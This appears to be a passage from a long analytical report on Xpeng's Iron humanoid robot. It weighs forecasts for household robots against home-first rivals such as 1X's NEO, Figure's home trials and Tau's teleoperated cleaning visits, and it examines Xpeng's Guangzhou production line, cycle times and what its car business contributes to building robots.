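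The best reply to Brooks is that much housework does not need hands as good as a person's. A robot can fold a towel even if its grip is a centimetre off, and it can drop a cushion without damaging it. In September 2026 the American company Figure AI reported that its robot had completed about 56% of its attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes it had not trained in. Liu told Gong that the result still needed independent checking and was clearly not reliable enough for a commercial product, but that it showed progress in coping with unfamiliar places.

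This reply works for soft or sturdy objects but is weaker for wet glasses, sharp knives and shirt buttons, where the robot has to feel a slip before it shows up on camera. Brooks's argument therefore seems to limit which chores a robot could take on early, but it doesn't show that household robots are impossible. Of the two chores mentioned in coverage of Gu's interview, laundry looks easier than dishes in this respect.

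Companies can also collect the missing touch data by putting robots with good sensors to work. This would better support He Xiaopeng's plan to put robots in shops before homes if their first jobs involved more touching than guiding visitors does.

### Whether He Xiaopeng and Gu disagree

Gu's forecast was for the first robots in homes and He Xiaopeng's was for wider use, so both dates could be right. He Xiaopeng also applied a demanding standard, because his forecast was for what he calls advanced general-purpose robots. According to 东方财富网, he defines these as robots that take all their working instructions by voice, can work around the clock and do not need many people to maintain and manage them. A few robots from the small batches he expects first could go to private homes without contradicting either forecast.

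The chairman's May date also suggests that he, supposedly the cautious one, has been bolder than Gu, at least in front of his own staff. His date for "more homes", 2028, fits the headline version of Gu's forecast but is earlier than the conditional version allows.

Gu also told Adorno, in the week of the CNBC interview, that Xpeng wanted a robot it could put "into offices, stores, and lobbies." According to Electrek, when journalists asked him a year earlier why investors valued Tesla so much more highly than Xpeng, he pointed to Tesla's possibly premature announcements and said Xpeng preferred to have the technology first.

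They would disagree if Gu meant that an Iron sold in 2028 would do a range of chores in an ordinary home without help. He Xiaopeng expects the next two years to go into making robots safe and adaptable enough for businesses, which leaves no time for the harder problem of homes. His remarks about cleaning and caregiving make that reading even less likely. According to 龚, people in the industry expect the first robots in ordinary homes, three to five years from now, to patrol the house, fetch things, do simple tidying or give elderly people non-medical help, a list that doesn't include laundry or dishes.

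The two forecasts differ in how much human help they allow. Gu's allows for a robot that calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck, while He Xiaopeng's definition excludes one that needs much looking after. Xpeng could place a few hundred Irons in homes in 2028 with staff in Guangzhou watching over them, which would make Gu right about the date but wouldn't meet He Xiaopeng's definition.

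## The case for putting robots in homes now

Unlike Xpeng, a few robot makers are starting with households. The best known is 1X, which began in Norway in 2014 and now builds a humanoid called NEO in California. Its reason is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from the huge variety of text on the internet, and Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, argues that homes offer robots the closest thing to that variety. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no existing archive records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup. A company with robots in people's homes can collect that information and use it to improve the robot, which helps it sell more robots and collect more data.

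The case for starting before the robot is ready also assumes that early buyers will put up with faults and that remote staff can do the chores the robot hasn't learned. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) describes 1X's business similarly, with gentle hardware and backup from human operators getting NEO into homes early and the AI catching up later. He Xiaopeng's five-level scale doesn't allow for this, because it requires a robot to cope with little supervision before it is suitable for a home.

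### NEO's body and price

1X designed NEO to do less damage when it makes a mistake. The robot is 168 cm tall, almost the same height as Iron, but weighs about 30 kg to Iron's 62 kg. If both fell over from standing, NEO would hit the floor, or a person, with roughly half the energy. It wears a soft knit suit and runs at about 22 decibels, quieter than a modern refrigerator, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. A polymer lattice under the suit serves as padding.

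Motors move the joints by pulling on tendons made of braided cord, much as muscles do in a human arm. 钟 reports that every axis of the hand can control its force and be "back-driven", meaning the motor gives way if somebody pushes against the finger. A stiff geared joint would tend to resist. The hand has 22 degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm, one more than Iron's, and three in the wrist. 1X says the hand is waterproof enough to wash, which would matter at a sink, where Iron's splash resistance would not be enough.

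Sensors in the fingers of 1X's robot hand measure pressure and sideways force, and detect when an object starts to slip. In a video the company released in July 2026, the hand picks grapes, screws in a light bulb and assembles Lego. When a grape starts to slip, the hand can support it from below instead of squeezing harder. This is close to the skill Rodney Brooks expects today's humanoids to lack. But 钟, citing an interview in WIRED, adds that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) likewise describes the hands as impressive but the autonomy as still missing.

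Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that 1X's NEO robot costs $20,000 to buy, or $499 a month by subscription for at least six months. A subscriber could try the robot for $2,994 and would take about 40 months to pay as much as a buyer. The subscription looks like the safer choice because 1X expects to improve NEO through software updates, and a subscriber leaves 1X with more of the risk that those improvements come slowly.

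### What the owner consents to

From the first day, according to The Robot Report, NEO is supposed to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who guides the robot through the job while wearing a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from its cameras. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes an operator using a Quest 3. The session gets the chore done and gives 1X an example for training NEO's AI.

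The owner therefore agrees to let a stranger look around the house and to let 1X learn from what happens there. The owner can mark rooms that NEO must not enter, and the software can blur people's faces. When 1X opened preorders in October 2025, DroneXL (2025) objected that NEO could not yet fold laundry or load a dishwasher on its own, so buyers would depend on the operators for the chores in the advertising. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that anyone taking delivery in 2026 would have to accept this.

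That frankness makes the practice easier to defend, but the practice still makes NEO unlike an appliance, at least at first. An owner can use a dishwasher at any hour, but if NEO hasn't learned to load it, the owner has to book an appointment with somebody at 1X.

### Where the first NEOs went

1X says it took 10,000 preorders in the first five days, enough to fill a year's production. Each order required only a $200 deposit, so the preorders show a lot of curiosity but are weaker evidence of how many people will pay the remaining $19,800.

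In 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a statement of 30 April, Børnich wrote that customers' most common question was "Where is my NEO?" He answered that some would get theirs in 2026 and others later. By then, the factory in Hayward had begun what 1X calls full-scale production, with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year and a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. But the robots were going first to 1X employees to try at home.

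Actual output was probably far below capacity. 1X said it had made 17,000 motors in Hayward since production began. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists 75 degrees of freedom for NEO, including 44 in the hands. With one motor for each, 17,000 motors would be enough for about 227 robots, or about 550 if 1X's count leaves out the small hand motors. Either way, by the end of April 1X had made enough motors for a few hundred NEOs, and it would have used some of them in testing.

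1X still plans to start delivering NEO in 2026, but the date has moved towards the end of the year. In April, eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) expected shipments throughout the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, written after the factory opened, reports that 1X plans its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. On 9 October, Mchunu still described NEO as a preorder. In early November, 1X was in the news for a different product, a NEO head without a body that sits on a shelf and controls smart-home devices (Koetsier, 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*). As of early December, there seems to be no public count of NEOs in customers' homes. 1X may still meet its date with a handful of deliveries, but most of the thousands of households that ordered in the first week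 will be waiting into 2027.

### Figure's thirty homes

Figure AI, a robotics company based in San Jose, has put its robots in homes for testing, not as deliveries to customers. On 17 September 2026 it reported a 56% success rate in a 30-home trial. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), and nobody controlled the robots remotely, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026). Although Figure ran the test itself, these conditions make the result more informative than a much higher success rate from a robot with an operator.

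Figure achieved this result using a method that 1X's argument doesn't anticipate. It has committed about a billion dollars over a year to paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9% of its attempts. The trial therefore supports the claim that robots need data from homes, but weakens the claim that a company has to put robots in homes to get it.

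If Figure paid $50 for each hour of film, a billion dollars would buy 20 million hours, far more than a few hundred robots could record in several years. But film doesn't record touch, which is the weakness Brooks identified. The towels and bedding in Figure's trial take little sense of touch to handle, so a test with wine glasses would better show whether film is enough.

### Home robots in China

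The Chinese company GigaAI put its household robot, the SeeLight S1, on wheels, so it can't climb stairs but doesn't have to balance while it reaches into a cupboard. GigaAI unveiled the S1 on 20 May 2026, and the first 100 had entered household testing by early June, according to *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). In a model flat in Wuhan, one S1 took out bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher while a second robot dealt with clothes.

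The time is respectable, but the company can arrange a model flat and rehearse in it, so an equally quick breakfast in any of the 100 test households would be stronger evidence.

X Square, a Shenzhen company, sends a cleaning robot to paying clients' homes along with a human cleaner. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes a three-hour visit in which the robot wiped surfaces, cleaned a cat's litter box, changed the bin liners and took the rubbish to the door. The robot and the cleaner folded a duvet together, and the cleaner talked to the client and did the deep disinfection. The account mentions no errors, but it comes from a local government with an interest in promoting its robot industry. Sending a cleaner with the robot is still sensible, because a person in the room can pick up a dropped cup and a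 remote operator may not be able to.

### What reviewers saw in San Francisco

The most useful independent accounts of humanoids in ordinary homes concern Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that sells cleaning visits, not robots. The visits began in late July 2026 for selected applicants. *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* (PYMNTS) reports that the robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the rubbish and clear light clutter, and that an adult has to stay at home throughout. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) confirmed in December that Tau usually sends two robots and that a person at a central location operates each one with some help from AI.

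Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes how a reporter for the magazine booked a visit without at first saying they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and the company didn't charge for the visit. A second cleaning went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The magazine judged the robots thorough but slow.

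Some of those failures would not have happened to a robot that worked without a remote operator. The heat stopped the operator's equipment, and the robot stopped with it. Remote help therefore adds weak points, such as the network and the control station.

Tau's robots make beds and fold laundry by copying an operator's motions, which sensors relay to them. Their 3D-printed claws are much simpler than the hands of NEO or Iron. By early November, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, about two a day since the launch.

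Gatsby, another company in the San Francisco Bay Area, sent a humanoid to a paying customer's flat for about three hours. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that the robot "worked alone in the apartment." That could mean that it worked autonomously or only that no one was in the room with it, a difference that matters a great deal when judging the technology.

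The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a humanoid for a year, much longer than any of these visits. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) highlights three practical problems from her talk: the robot broke crockery, its 60 kg weight and body-sized case made it hard to move, and no company would insure it. Iron is slightly heavier.

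### Whether remote help proves anything

Critics object that a robot cleaning a home under a person's remote control does not show that home robots work. humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* calls the service a supervised deployment with a narrow set of chores, and asks for less polished evidence of how long jobs take, which ones Tau refuses, and how often operators step in. In the same article, the roboticist Ken Goldberg says that picking things up off the floor and wiping around and under objects are hard for these machines even when a human can steer them.

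The economics support the objection. A weekly visit with two robots costs $60. If it lasts an hour, the $60 has to cover two operators and the cost of driving the robots to the house before Tau recovers anything on the machines, which are worth about $55,000 each. One human cleaner could do the same job, so for now the robots increase the labour a cleaning takes. MarketWatch reports that Tau sets its price with data collection in mind, and customers get a cheap clean while Tau trains its robots in their homes.

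The makers reply that human operators will do less of the work over time. If a robot needed an operator for a tenth of its working time, one person could look after nearly ten robots, allowing for moments when two need help at once, and the business would start to become viable. Weinzierl says Tau's robot can already vacuum and mop without help. In January, 1X (2026) announced a "World Model" trained on internet video and then on robot data. The company says the model lets NEO attempt tasks with objects and in places that are new to it.

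This reply is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Cheap disc-shaped robots have vacuumed and mopped on their own for years, so Weinzierl's example shows little progress on the rest of the housework. 1X still used remote control for part of the hand video it released six months after announcing the World Model. Figure provides better evidence, because its robots had no operators. Data from Tau or 1X showing a fall in operator minutes per hour of work would be more convincing than any video.

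Remote control is a good way to test whether a robot's body is good enough. If a person can make a bed using a robot's plastic claws by remote control, the claws are adequate for making beds and the missing part is the software.

### What this implies for Xpeng's showrooms

Before sending Iron to any home, Xpeng could use that test by having an operator try to load a dishwasher or fold a shirt with the robot in the mock-up home from the November video. If a skilled person can't do the chore through Iron's hands, no software update will fix that, and Xpeng would find out years before a customer did. If the operator succeeds easily, Xpeng would know that 21 degrees of freedom in each hand are enough and could concentrate on training.

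The home-first makers' experience counts against Xpeng's plan less than their argument suggests. A showroom supplies almost no examples of housework, but a company can buy them, as Figure does, while its robots earn money elsewhere. Xpeng could close Tau's lead of two cleanings a day without much difficulty. It would still lack experience of the faults that only real homes bring out, such as those involving stairs and dripping taps. It could gain some of that experience by lending robots to its own staff, as 1X does, though reports of its plans don't mention this.

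Tau's service also makes Gu's forecast less significant if the forecast is read loosely. In the summer of 2026, humanoids were wiping counters in private homes, each with a human operator. An Iron that did the same in 2028 would satisfy the forecast but leave Xpeng about two years behind a small start-up. To be ahead, Iron would have to do the work with much less human help.

1X's experience also suggests that Iron could take a long time to reach homes. 1X designed NEO for homes from the start, but deliveries to customers remain unconfirmed more than seven months after it announced full-scale production. Xpeng will start production in January 2027 with a robot twice as heavy, and its first customers will be businesses. Even if Xpeng decided in spring 2027 to offer Iron to households, a comparable delay would push the first deliveries to the end of the year or later.

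## What Xpeng's car business brings to building robots

Xpeng already builds more than 100,000 cars a quarter, so it expects to increase robot production faster than a start-up such as 1X. Its car business gives the robot project chips, AI training systems, suppliers, quality engineers and showrooms. It helps much less with fingers, touch sensors and soft skin, which matter more for housework than for greeting customers.

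### The production line in Guangzhou

Xpeng opened its humanoid robot production line on 8 September 2026. According to TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026), Xpeng's own team designed and built the line, and adapted quality control from its car plants to the finer precision that robots need. 快科技's *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用* (2026) reports that the line covers both component and whole-robot assembly, without hoists or conveyor belts. Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026) adds that robots help assemble the robots. These are presumably industrial arms like those in car plants, since Xpeng has not claimed that Irons build one another.

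Xpeng says it has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes, but its release doesn't define a core process, so the figure gives little idea of how much human labour remains. If machines did 41 of 50 core steps, the line would be 82% automated, but the nine steps left to people could take longer than the other 41 combined if they included threading cables through the wrists and fitting the skin. Gasgoo's account of He Xiaopeng's November speech describes the line as fully automated, but the September figure of more than 80% is more specific and safer to use.

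Even 80% automation would be high for Iron's line, which consists largely of assembly. In car plants, machines do most of the welding and painting, but people still do much of the final assembly, where parts are floppy or hard to reach. Xpeng therefore could not simply copy the most automated parts of its car plants.

After assembly, the robot is inspected and walks some tens of metres, according to 创业最前线's article on the opening, *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026). The walk is a sensible test as well as good publicity, because the robot can't complete it unless its legs, waist, balance sensors, battery and computers all work together. It doesn't test the fingers, and it may not reveal a badly calibrated arm. If the shoulder is one degree from where the software assumes it is, a hand 60 cm from the shoulder ends up about a centimetre off target, which hardly affects walking but could make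 the robot miss the handle of a cup.

Automated stations can also record the work they do on each robot. If a wrist fails in a showroom, Xpeng can look up its assembly, test and calibration data and check other robots from the same batch. Car companies have long traced faulty parts this way to find which vehicles to recall.

Xpeng calls its Iron production line the world's first automated line for advanced humanoids. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that nobody has independently verified this claim, but considers a working line stronger evidence that Xpeng intends to manufacture the robot than another prototype or stage show would be.

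### What "production validation" means

In November, He Xiaopeng said that the first Iron had "cleared production validation". Manufacturers normally validate a new product in two stages. Design validation checks that the product works, using prototypes that may be handmade. Production validation checks that it still works when the factory builds it with the final parts, tools and procedures. A robot can pass the first stage and fail the second if, for example, a machine tightens its wrist slightly more than a technician did.

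Gasgoo's account doesn't list the tests Xpeng ran or the standard the robot had to meet, and it refers to only one unit. One good robot shows that the line can produce a good Iron, but not what share will be good. Manufacturers call the share that passes inspection without rework the first-pass yield, and 创业最前线 names it among the figures that will determine which humanoids reach a real market.

Iron has 76 driven axes, so even a low fault rate per axis can leave many robots with a fault. If each axis has a 99% chance of being right first time, and faults occur independently, only about 47% of robots would leave the line without a faulty axis (0.99 to the power of 76). With a 99.9% chance for each axis, the share rises to about 93%. Car companies are good at reducing faults from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and this is a better argument for Xpeng's background than the 80% figure.

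The robot that walked off the line in September may also have differed from the one due in January. 快科技 still listed Iron with the height and weight of the 2024 version, not those of the smaller robot Xpeng presented in November. If those figures were right, Xpeng changed the body after opening the line and had to adapt its tools, but the article may have repeated old dimensions.

### Two sites with different purposes

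On 25 February 2026, Xpeng announced a manufacturing base in Guangzhou's Tianhe District with a reported floor area of 110,000 square metres. Gasgoo's *XPENG Officially Establishes Full-Chain Mass Production Base for Humanoid Robots* reports that the first phase would consist of robot workshops and supporting facilities. Xpeng trains Iron's software at a separate 50,000-square-metre site, the Robot Data Factory, according to *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026). Because the data factory is used for training, its area does not indicate how many robots Xpeng can build.

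The current production line's exact location is less clear. Xpeng says it is in Guangzhou, and He Xiaopeng said in November that the company had built a dedicated robot factory. That factory could be the first phase of the Tianhe base, but the line opened only six and a half months after Xpeng announced the base, so it could also be in another building. The 110,000 square metres may therefore not be the size of the factory now in operation.

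### From 150 seconds to a million robots

At full capacity, the line is supposed to finish one robot every two and a half minutes. That makes 192 robots in an eight-hour shift and 48,000 over 250 working days, close to the annual figure of around 50,000 in eWeek's *XPENG CEO Leads Humanoid Robot Push as Mass Production Nears* (2026). The two figures therefore seem to describe the same plan, with one shift a day and hardly any stoppages. A second shift would double the theoretical maximum without a new line.

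Xpeng and its executives have given several other targets. The last column of the table converts each into the average time between finished robots, assuming the same eight-hour shift and 250 days.

| Target | Source of the target | Robots a year | One robot every |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 a month at first | Xpeng, July 2026 | 12,000 | 10 minutes |
| "Tens of thousands" in 2027 | Brian Gu, November 2026 | At least 20,000 | 6 minutes |
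| Around 50,000 a year | Xpeng's plan as reported in June 2026 | 50,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| One million a year by 2030 | Xpeng's goal as reported by Electrek | 1,000,000 | 7 seconds |

Xpeng's starting goal of 1,000 robots a month would use about a quarter of the line's single-shift capacity, since the line could build that many in little more than five shifts at full speed. Ren reported in July that Xpeng expected to reach this rate by the end of 2026, but the company has since moved the start of mass production to January 2027.

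Gu's target for 2027, "tens of thousands" of robots, is harder. If Xpeng builds 1,000 robots in January and raises monthly output in equal steps to 4,000 in December, it will make 30,000 over the year. If it makes 1,000 a month through June and 2,000 a month after that, it will make 18,000, too few to count as "tens of thousands". Xpeng therefore has only a few months to solve the problems of a new production line.

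Two articles from the week the line opened give a figure of "several thousand" for 2027. 创业最前线 describes it as planned monthly output, which agrees well with Gu's figure. DoNews' *9527号IRON，为什么是何小鹏写给小鹏机器人的"逆袭宣言* (2026) says only that capacity will climb to several thousand within the year, without specifying whether that is monthly or annual. An annual figure would be far below Gu's, but DoNews probably meant monthly capacity too, since even the opening goal of 1,000 a month implies 12,000 a year.

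The million-robot goal is ambiguous in a similar way. Ren reports that in November 2025 He Xiaopeng expected to have sold a million robots by 2030. Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* gives the goal as a million a year. Making that many each year would require about 21 production lines like the present one running a single shift, or seven running around the clock.

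A cumulative total of a million would be easier to reach, but it is hard to reconcile with He Xiaopeng's forecast a year later of batches of between 10,000 and 100,000 advanced humanoids in the next few years. If Xpeng made 30,000 robots in 2027 and 100,000 in each of the following two years, it would still have to make 770,000 in 2030 to reach a million. The newer, smaller forecast is the better guide, and the million is best read as an ambition.

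### Why cycle time is not output

Cycle time is the time between one finished robot and the next, which is much shorter than the time it takes to build one. If a line has 60 stations and each robot spends 150 seconds at each, a robot takes two and a half hours to build, but the line finishes one every 150 seconds because it works on 60 at once.

A production line can run only as fast as its slowest station. If fitting the hands takes five minutes, the line will finish one robot every five minutes however fast the other stations are, and annual output will fall from 48,000 to 24,000. Xpeng could add a second hand-fitting station, but it may not discover such bottlenecks until the line runs at production speed.

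Stoppages and faults reduce the number further. If the line runs for 80% of the planned time and 90% of its robots are fit to ship, it will deliver about 34,600 of the theoretical 48,000. These percentages are illustrative, since Xpeng has published neither, but matching them would be a good first-year result for a new factory building a new product.

The supply of parts can limit output more than assembly speed does. At 192 robots a shift, the line needs 384 hands every working day. If the hand workshop can make only 100 a day, the line can complete only 50 robots, even if the cycle time is reduced to 100 seconds. A year's output of 48,000 robots would need more than two million driven finger axes.

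Xpeng also needs somewhere to send the robots. 宋思杭's *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产* (Huxiu, 2026) points out that the public easily confuses mass production, robots leaving the line and shipments, and asks why Xpeng is starting mass production before it has many real orders. By 26 November, Xpeng had not disclosed the size of any outside orders. Two days later, Faisal reported a first purchase order, linked to the P7 at the Guangzhou Auto Show. Because the P7 is Xpeng's own car, the buyer may have been another part of the company.

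The largest group of Irons reported from the November events was the eight at Auto Guangzhou (Monika, 2026, *XPENG showcases eight IRON robots at Auto Guangzhou*). At its full rate, the production line would make that many in 20 minutes. Xpeng may have made more than it showed, since a car stand has little room for robots, but the public evidence for volume production still consists of plans. Monthly shipments to customers outside Xpeng would be much better evidence.

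### What carries over from cars

The Turing chip carries over most directly from cars to robots. Xpeng designed it for its cars and puts three in each Iron, so 50,000 robots would need 150,000 chips. Xpeng would spread the design cost over those chips and the ones in its cars. A robot company without cars would have to buy its chips from another company or recover the whole design cost from far fewer machines.

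Iron shares an architecture with Xpeng's cars, but only part of the model training carries over. According to 创业最前线, Xpeng can reuse much of the software that interprets images and language, along with its training tools and computing systems, but it has to start again on the data about handling objects, the way the model represents movements, and the limits that keep those movements safe.

Hundreds of thousands of Xpeng's cars record steering, braking and camera images in much the same format, but data on handling objects remain scarce. Once Xpeng has handling data, it can apply the routine it uses for cars. Its engineers know how to find the rare cases in which a model fails, train on them, test the new version and release it.

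According to Huxiu, Xpeng's head, He Xiaopeng, said that a robot needs a different kind of brain because it has so many more degrees of freedom than a car, and that carmakers can't simply copy their driver-assistance experience. His warning carries more weight than Xpeng's advertising of a shared AI system because he runs the company.

Xpeng's experience with car cameras also carries over only partly to robots. The company knows how to align several cameras and combine their images, and Iron adds nine microphones to locate voices. The robot also has a version of the automatic emergency braking that stops a car before it hits a pedestrian, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026). But a car's cameras mostly watch things several metres away in plain view, while a robot reaching for a cup often blocks its view of the cup with its own hand just when seeing it matters most.

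Xpeng's experience with car batteries helps only partly with Iron. The company knows how to manage charging, control heat and test packs for safety. However, it describes Iron's solid-state battery as an industry first in mass production, so it can't have made the same kind in volume for its cars. 凤凰网科技 reports that the battery stores 30% more energy than a conventional lithium battery of the same weight. That matters more in a robot, which has to carry its battery on two legs, but Iron will depend on a new component in its first year of production.

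Purchasing may be the largest advantage. DoNews reports, in an article with a promotional tone, that more than 85% of the robot's supply chain can overlap with that of Xpeng's cars, but it doesn't explain whether that figure counts suppliers, parts or money. Screws, cables, connectors and metal castings make up much of a robot's parts list but add little to the difficulty of building it. If the rest consists of the hands and joints, it could account for most of the cost.

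Even so, Xpeng's experience with car suppliers is useful. It knows many firms that make precise parts in large numbers, and it can inspect their factories, bargain over price and find another supplier if one fails. 宋思杭 expects this to spare Xpeng some wasted effort in moving from prototype to mass production. A supplier may also give a small robot order more attention when it comes from a company that buys parts for hundreds of thousands of cars.

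Xpeng's showrooms give it an advantage that few robot makers have. It can try Iron out there and repair robots on the spot when they fail, and its foreign sales network could later sell and service them. 宋思杭 notes that the showrooms don't give Xpeng the same help in deploying Iron for other brands, because each would need the robot to know its products, handle its customer data and work with its sales system.

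Nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from Xpeng's car division are supporting the robot, according to Gasgoo. Most of them probably do so part-time, because this year's robot research budget of nearly 3 billion yuan would come to about 300,000 yuan per person, with nothing left for computing or parts. The figure better describes the pool of specialists Xpeng can call on than the size of its robot team. Those specialists are still valuable. When a joint overheats, for example, the robot engineers can ask a colleague who has spent ten years cooling car motors.

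Staff from Xpeng's car, powertrain, manufacturing, testing and AI divisions attended the May meeting on mass production, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Issues Internal Memo* (2026). Powertrain engineers are an especially good fit because they work on motors and gears, though usually much larger ones than a robot needs.

### What Xpeng has to make anew

Iron's fingers have no counterpart in a car. Each hand has 21 driven axes in a space about the size of a human palm, and every motor has to be small enough to fit but strong enough to grip. DoNews describes the hand as direct-drive, which normally means that a motor moves the joint with little or no gearing. Such a joint can respond quickly and give way when something pushes it, but a small motor without gears produces little force.

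Larger joints in humanoids usually need a reducer, a compact gearbox that trades speed for turning force. A motor might spin at 3,000 revolutions a minute, while an elbow needs to turn slowly and lift a shopping bag. With a 100-to-1 reducer, the elbow turns at 30 revolutions a minute with 100 times the motor's turning force, minus friction losses. The gears have to fit together with very little play, because slight looseness at the shoulder becomes a visible wobble at the fingertips.

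Many humanoids also use precision screws to turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Car suppliers have experience with both gears and screws, since cars contain gears and some steering systems use ball screws. But robot joints need parts that are smaller, lighter and able to reverse direction constantly, so suppliers can build on what they know but still have to develop new products.

Touch sensors are less like anything in a car. Iron's have to detect pressure, friction and slipping so the robot can adjust its grip, according to 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026). With more than 1,500 sensing points on each robot, a year's production of 48,000 robots would contain over 72 million. The factory has to connect and check them all, and they have to keep working after thousands of knocks.

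The soft covering is also new. 智东西 describes an outer skin over every joint and, beneath it, a layer whose elasticity varies across the body and which is softer at the buttocks than elsewhere. The closest car part is the seat, which has foam of different firmness under a stretched cover, but the robot's covering also has to bend at the knees thousands of times a day. Soft materials are also hard for factory machines to handle because they stretch and fold when gripped.

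Xpeng says it developed Iron's joints, hands, chips and operating system itself. That lets its engineers change a finger and its control software together, without waiting for a supplier. But outside firms may still make the gears, magnets and sensors that go into Xpeng's designs.

Xpeng's September release on the production line names no parts supplier. Investors have tried to guess, and 中财网's *小鹏IRON产线启用 人形机器人量产拐点将至* (2026) repeats brokers' recommendations of two Chinese car-parts makers, Tuopu Group and Joyson Electronics. The article documents a partnership between Tuopu and another robot company, 灵初智能, to mass-produce commercial and industrial robots to car-industry standards, but no contract between Xpeng and either Tuopu or Joyson. The recommendations are therefore evidence that car suppliers are moving into robots, but not that these two supply parts for Iron.

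### Whether a carmaker has an edge

He Xiaopeng said in September that building robots was about 20 times harder than building cars. He gave no measure of difficulty, so the number is a figure of speech. Jin (2026), in *XPeng признала*, reports that Xpeng had to develop its own hardware, software, key components and supply chain, and that it had been slow to show its robots mainly because it could not mass-produce them. This fits He Xiaopeng's remark that the production line had no model to follow, but it weakens the claim that most of the supply chain was already there.

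There is little sign so far that carmakers have an edge in building humanoids, though they could still have one if robots are even harder for other companies. According to Huxiu, the nine companies that shipped the most humanoids in 2025 were all Chinese firms specialising in robots and the AI that controls them. AGIBOT (2025), a Shanghai robot company with no car business, announced its 5,000th mass-produced humanoid in December 2025, nine months before Xpeng opened its line. UBTECH (2025), a Shenzhen company that also had no car business, began delivering a first batch of several hundred industrial humanoids in November 2025.

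Experience with making cars isn't enough to make robot production easy. Tesla has made far more electric cars than Xpeng and also designs its own chips, but Electrek reported in September that production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid was only due to begin around then and would be "quite slow" at first.

Xpeng can fairly answer a comparison of dates by saying that its robot is more complicated. 智东西 reports that its 76 degrees of freedom are more than twice the industry average, and 闫 notes that most humanoids so far have been built in small batches with a good deal of manual assembly. But the robot's complexity is a weaker answer to the suggestion that Xpeng should have begun with a simpler machine, since a showroom guide has little use for 42 finger axes.

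The better argument for Xpeng is that its methods suit large-scale production. A company can build a few thousand robots with skilled technicians adjusting each one by hand, and this may be sensible while orders are small and the design keeps changing. At 50,000 a year, it would need a very large number of technicians, and differences in their work would become a problem. At its planned speed, Xpeng's line would match AGIBOT's 5,000 robots in 26 shifts. If demand reaches tens of thousands a year, Xpeng's methods should start to give it an advantage, and robot specialists will have to learn the mass-production methods carmakers already use.

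Rivals may be able to buy much of that manufacturing knowledge, however. Through its partnership with Tuopu, the robot company 灵初智能 has access to car-industry manufacturing without the expense of making cars. Xpeng's chips, showrooms and staff are harder for rivals to obtain, so they are a more durable advantage than its suppliers.

Automating early also carries a risk, because a company may have to rebuild its automated line repeatedly if the product changes quickly, as 创业最前线 points out. Faisal reports that Xpeng already plans a next-generation humanoid, with deliveries in the second half of 2027, but may be confusing it with Iron's global rollout, which has the same date. If the report is correct, Xpeng could be altering the line within a year of starting production, when it should be bringing the cycle time down.

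Xpeng's car business helps with mass production, but household robots need suitable hands more urgently. The production line could build a few hundred household robots in two or three shifts, so factory capacity is unlikely to delay the first ones, but the hands could. If Xpeng makes the hands interchangeable, as He Xiaopeng has suggested, it could keep building the same body and fit household hands when they are ready, which would protect most of its investment in the line.

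## Whether robots can do housework reliably

To be useful at home, Iron needs better hands and software that lets it see what has to be done, order the steps sensibly, move without falling over and notice when something has gone wrong. Several robots can now do this some of the time. But in Figure AI's trial in 30 homes, the robots failed to complete more than four chores in ten, and Xpeng seems to have published no comparable results for Iron.

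### From "wash the dishes" to a moving hand

A robot told to wash the dishes in a kitchen with a dishwasher has to find the plates with its cameras and tell the dirty ones from the clean. A planning model then breaks the request into steps, such as opening the dishwasher, pulling out the rack and scraping a plate. The model also has to decide things the owner didn't mention, such as whether a wooden chopping board can go in. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that remote operators of today's home robots supply much of this judgement, as well as steering the arms.

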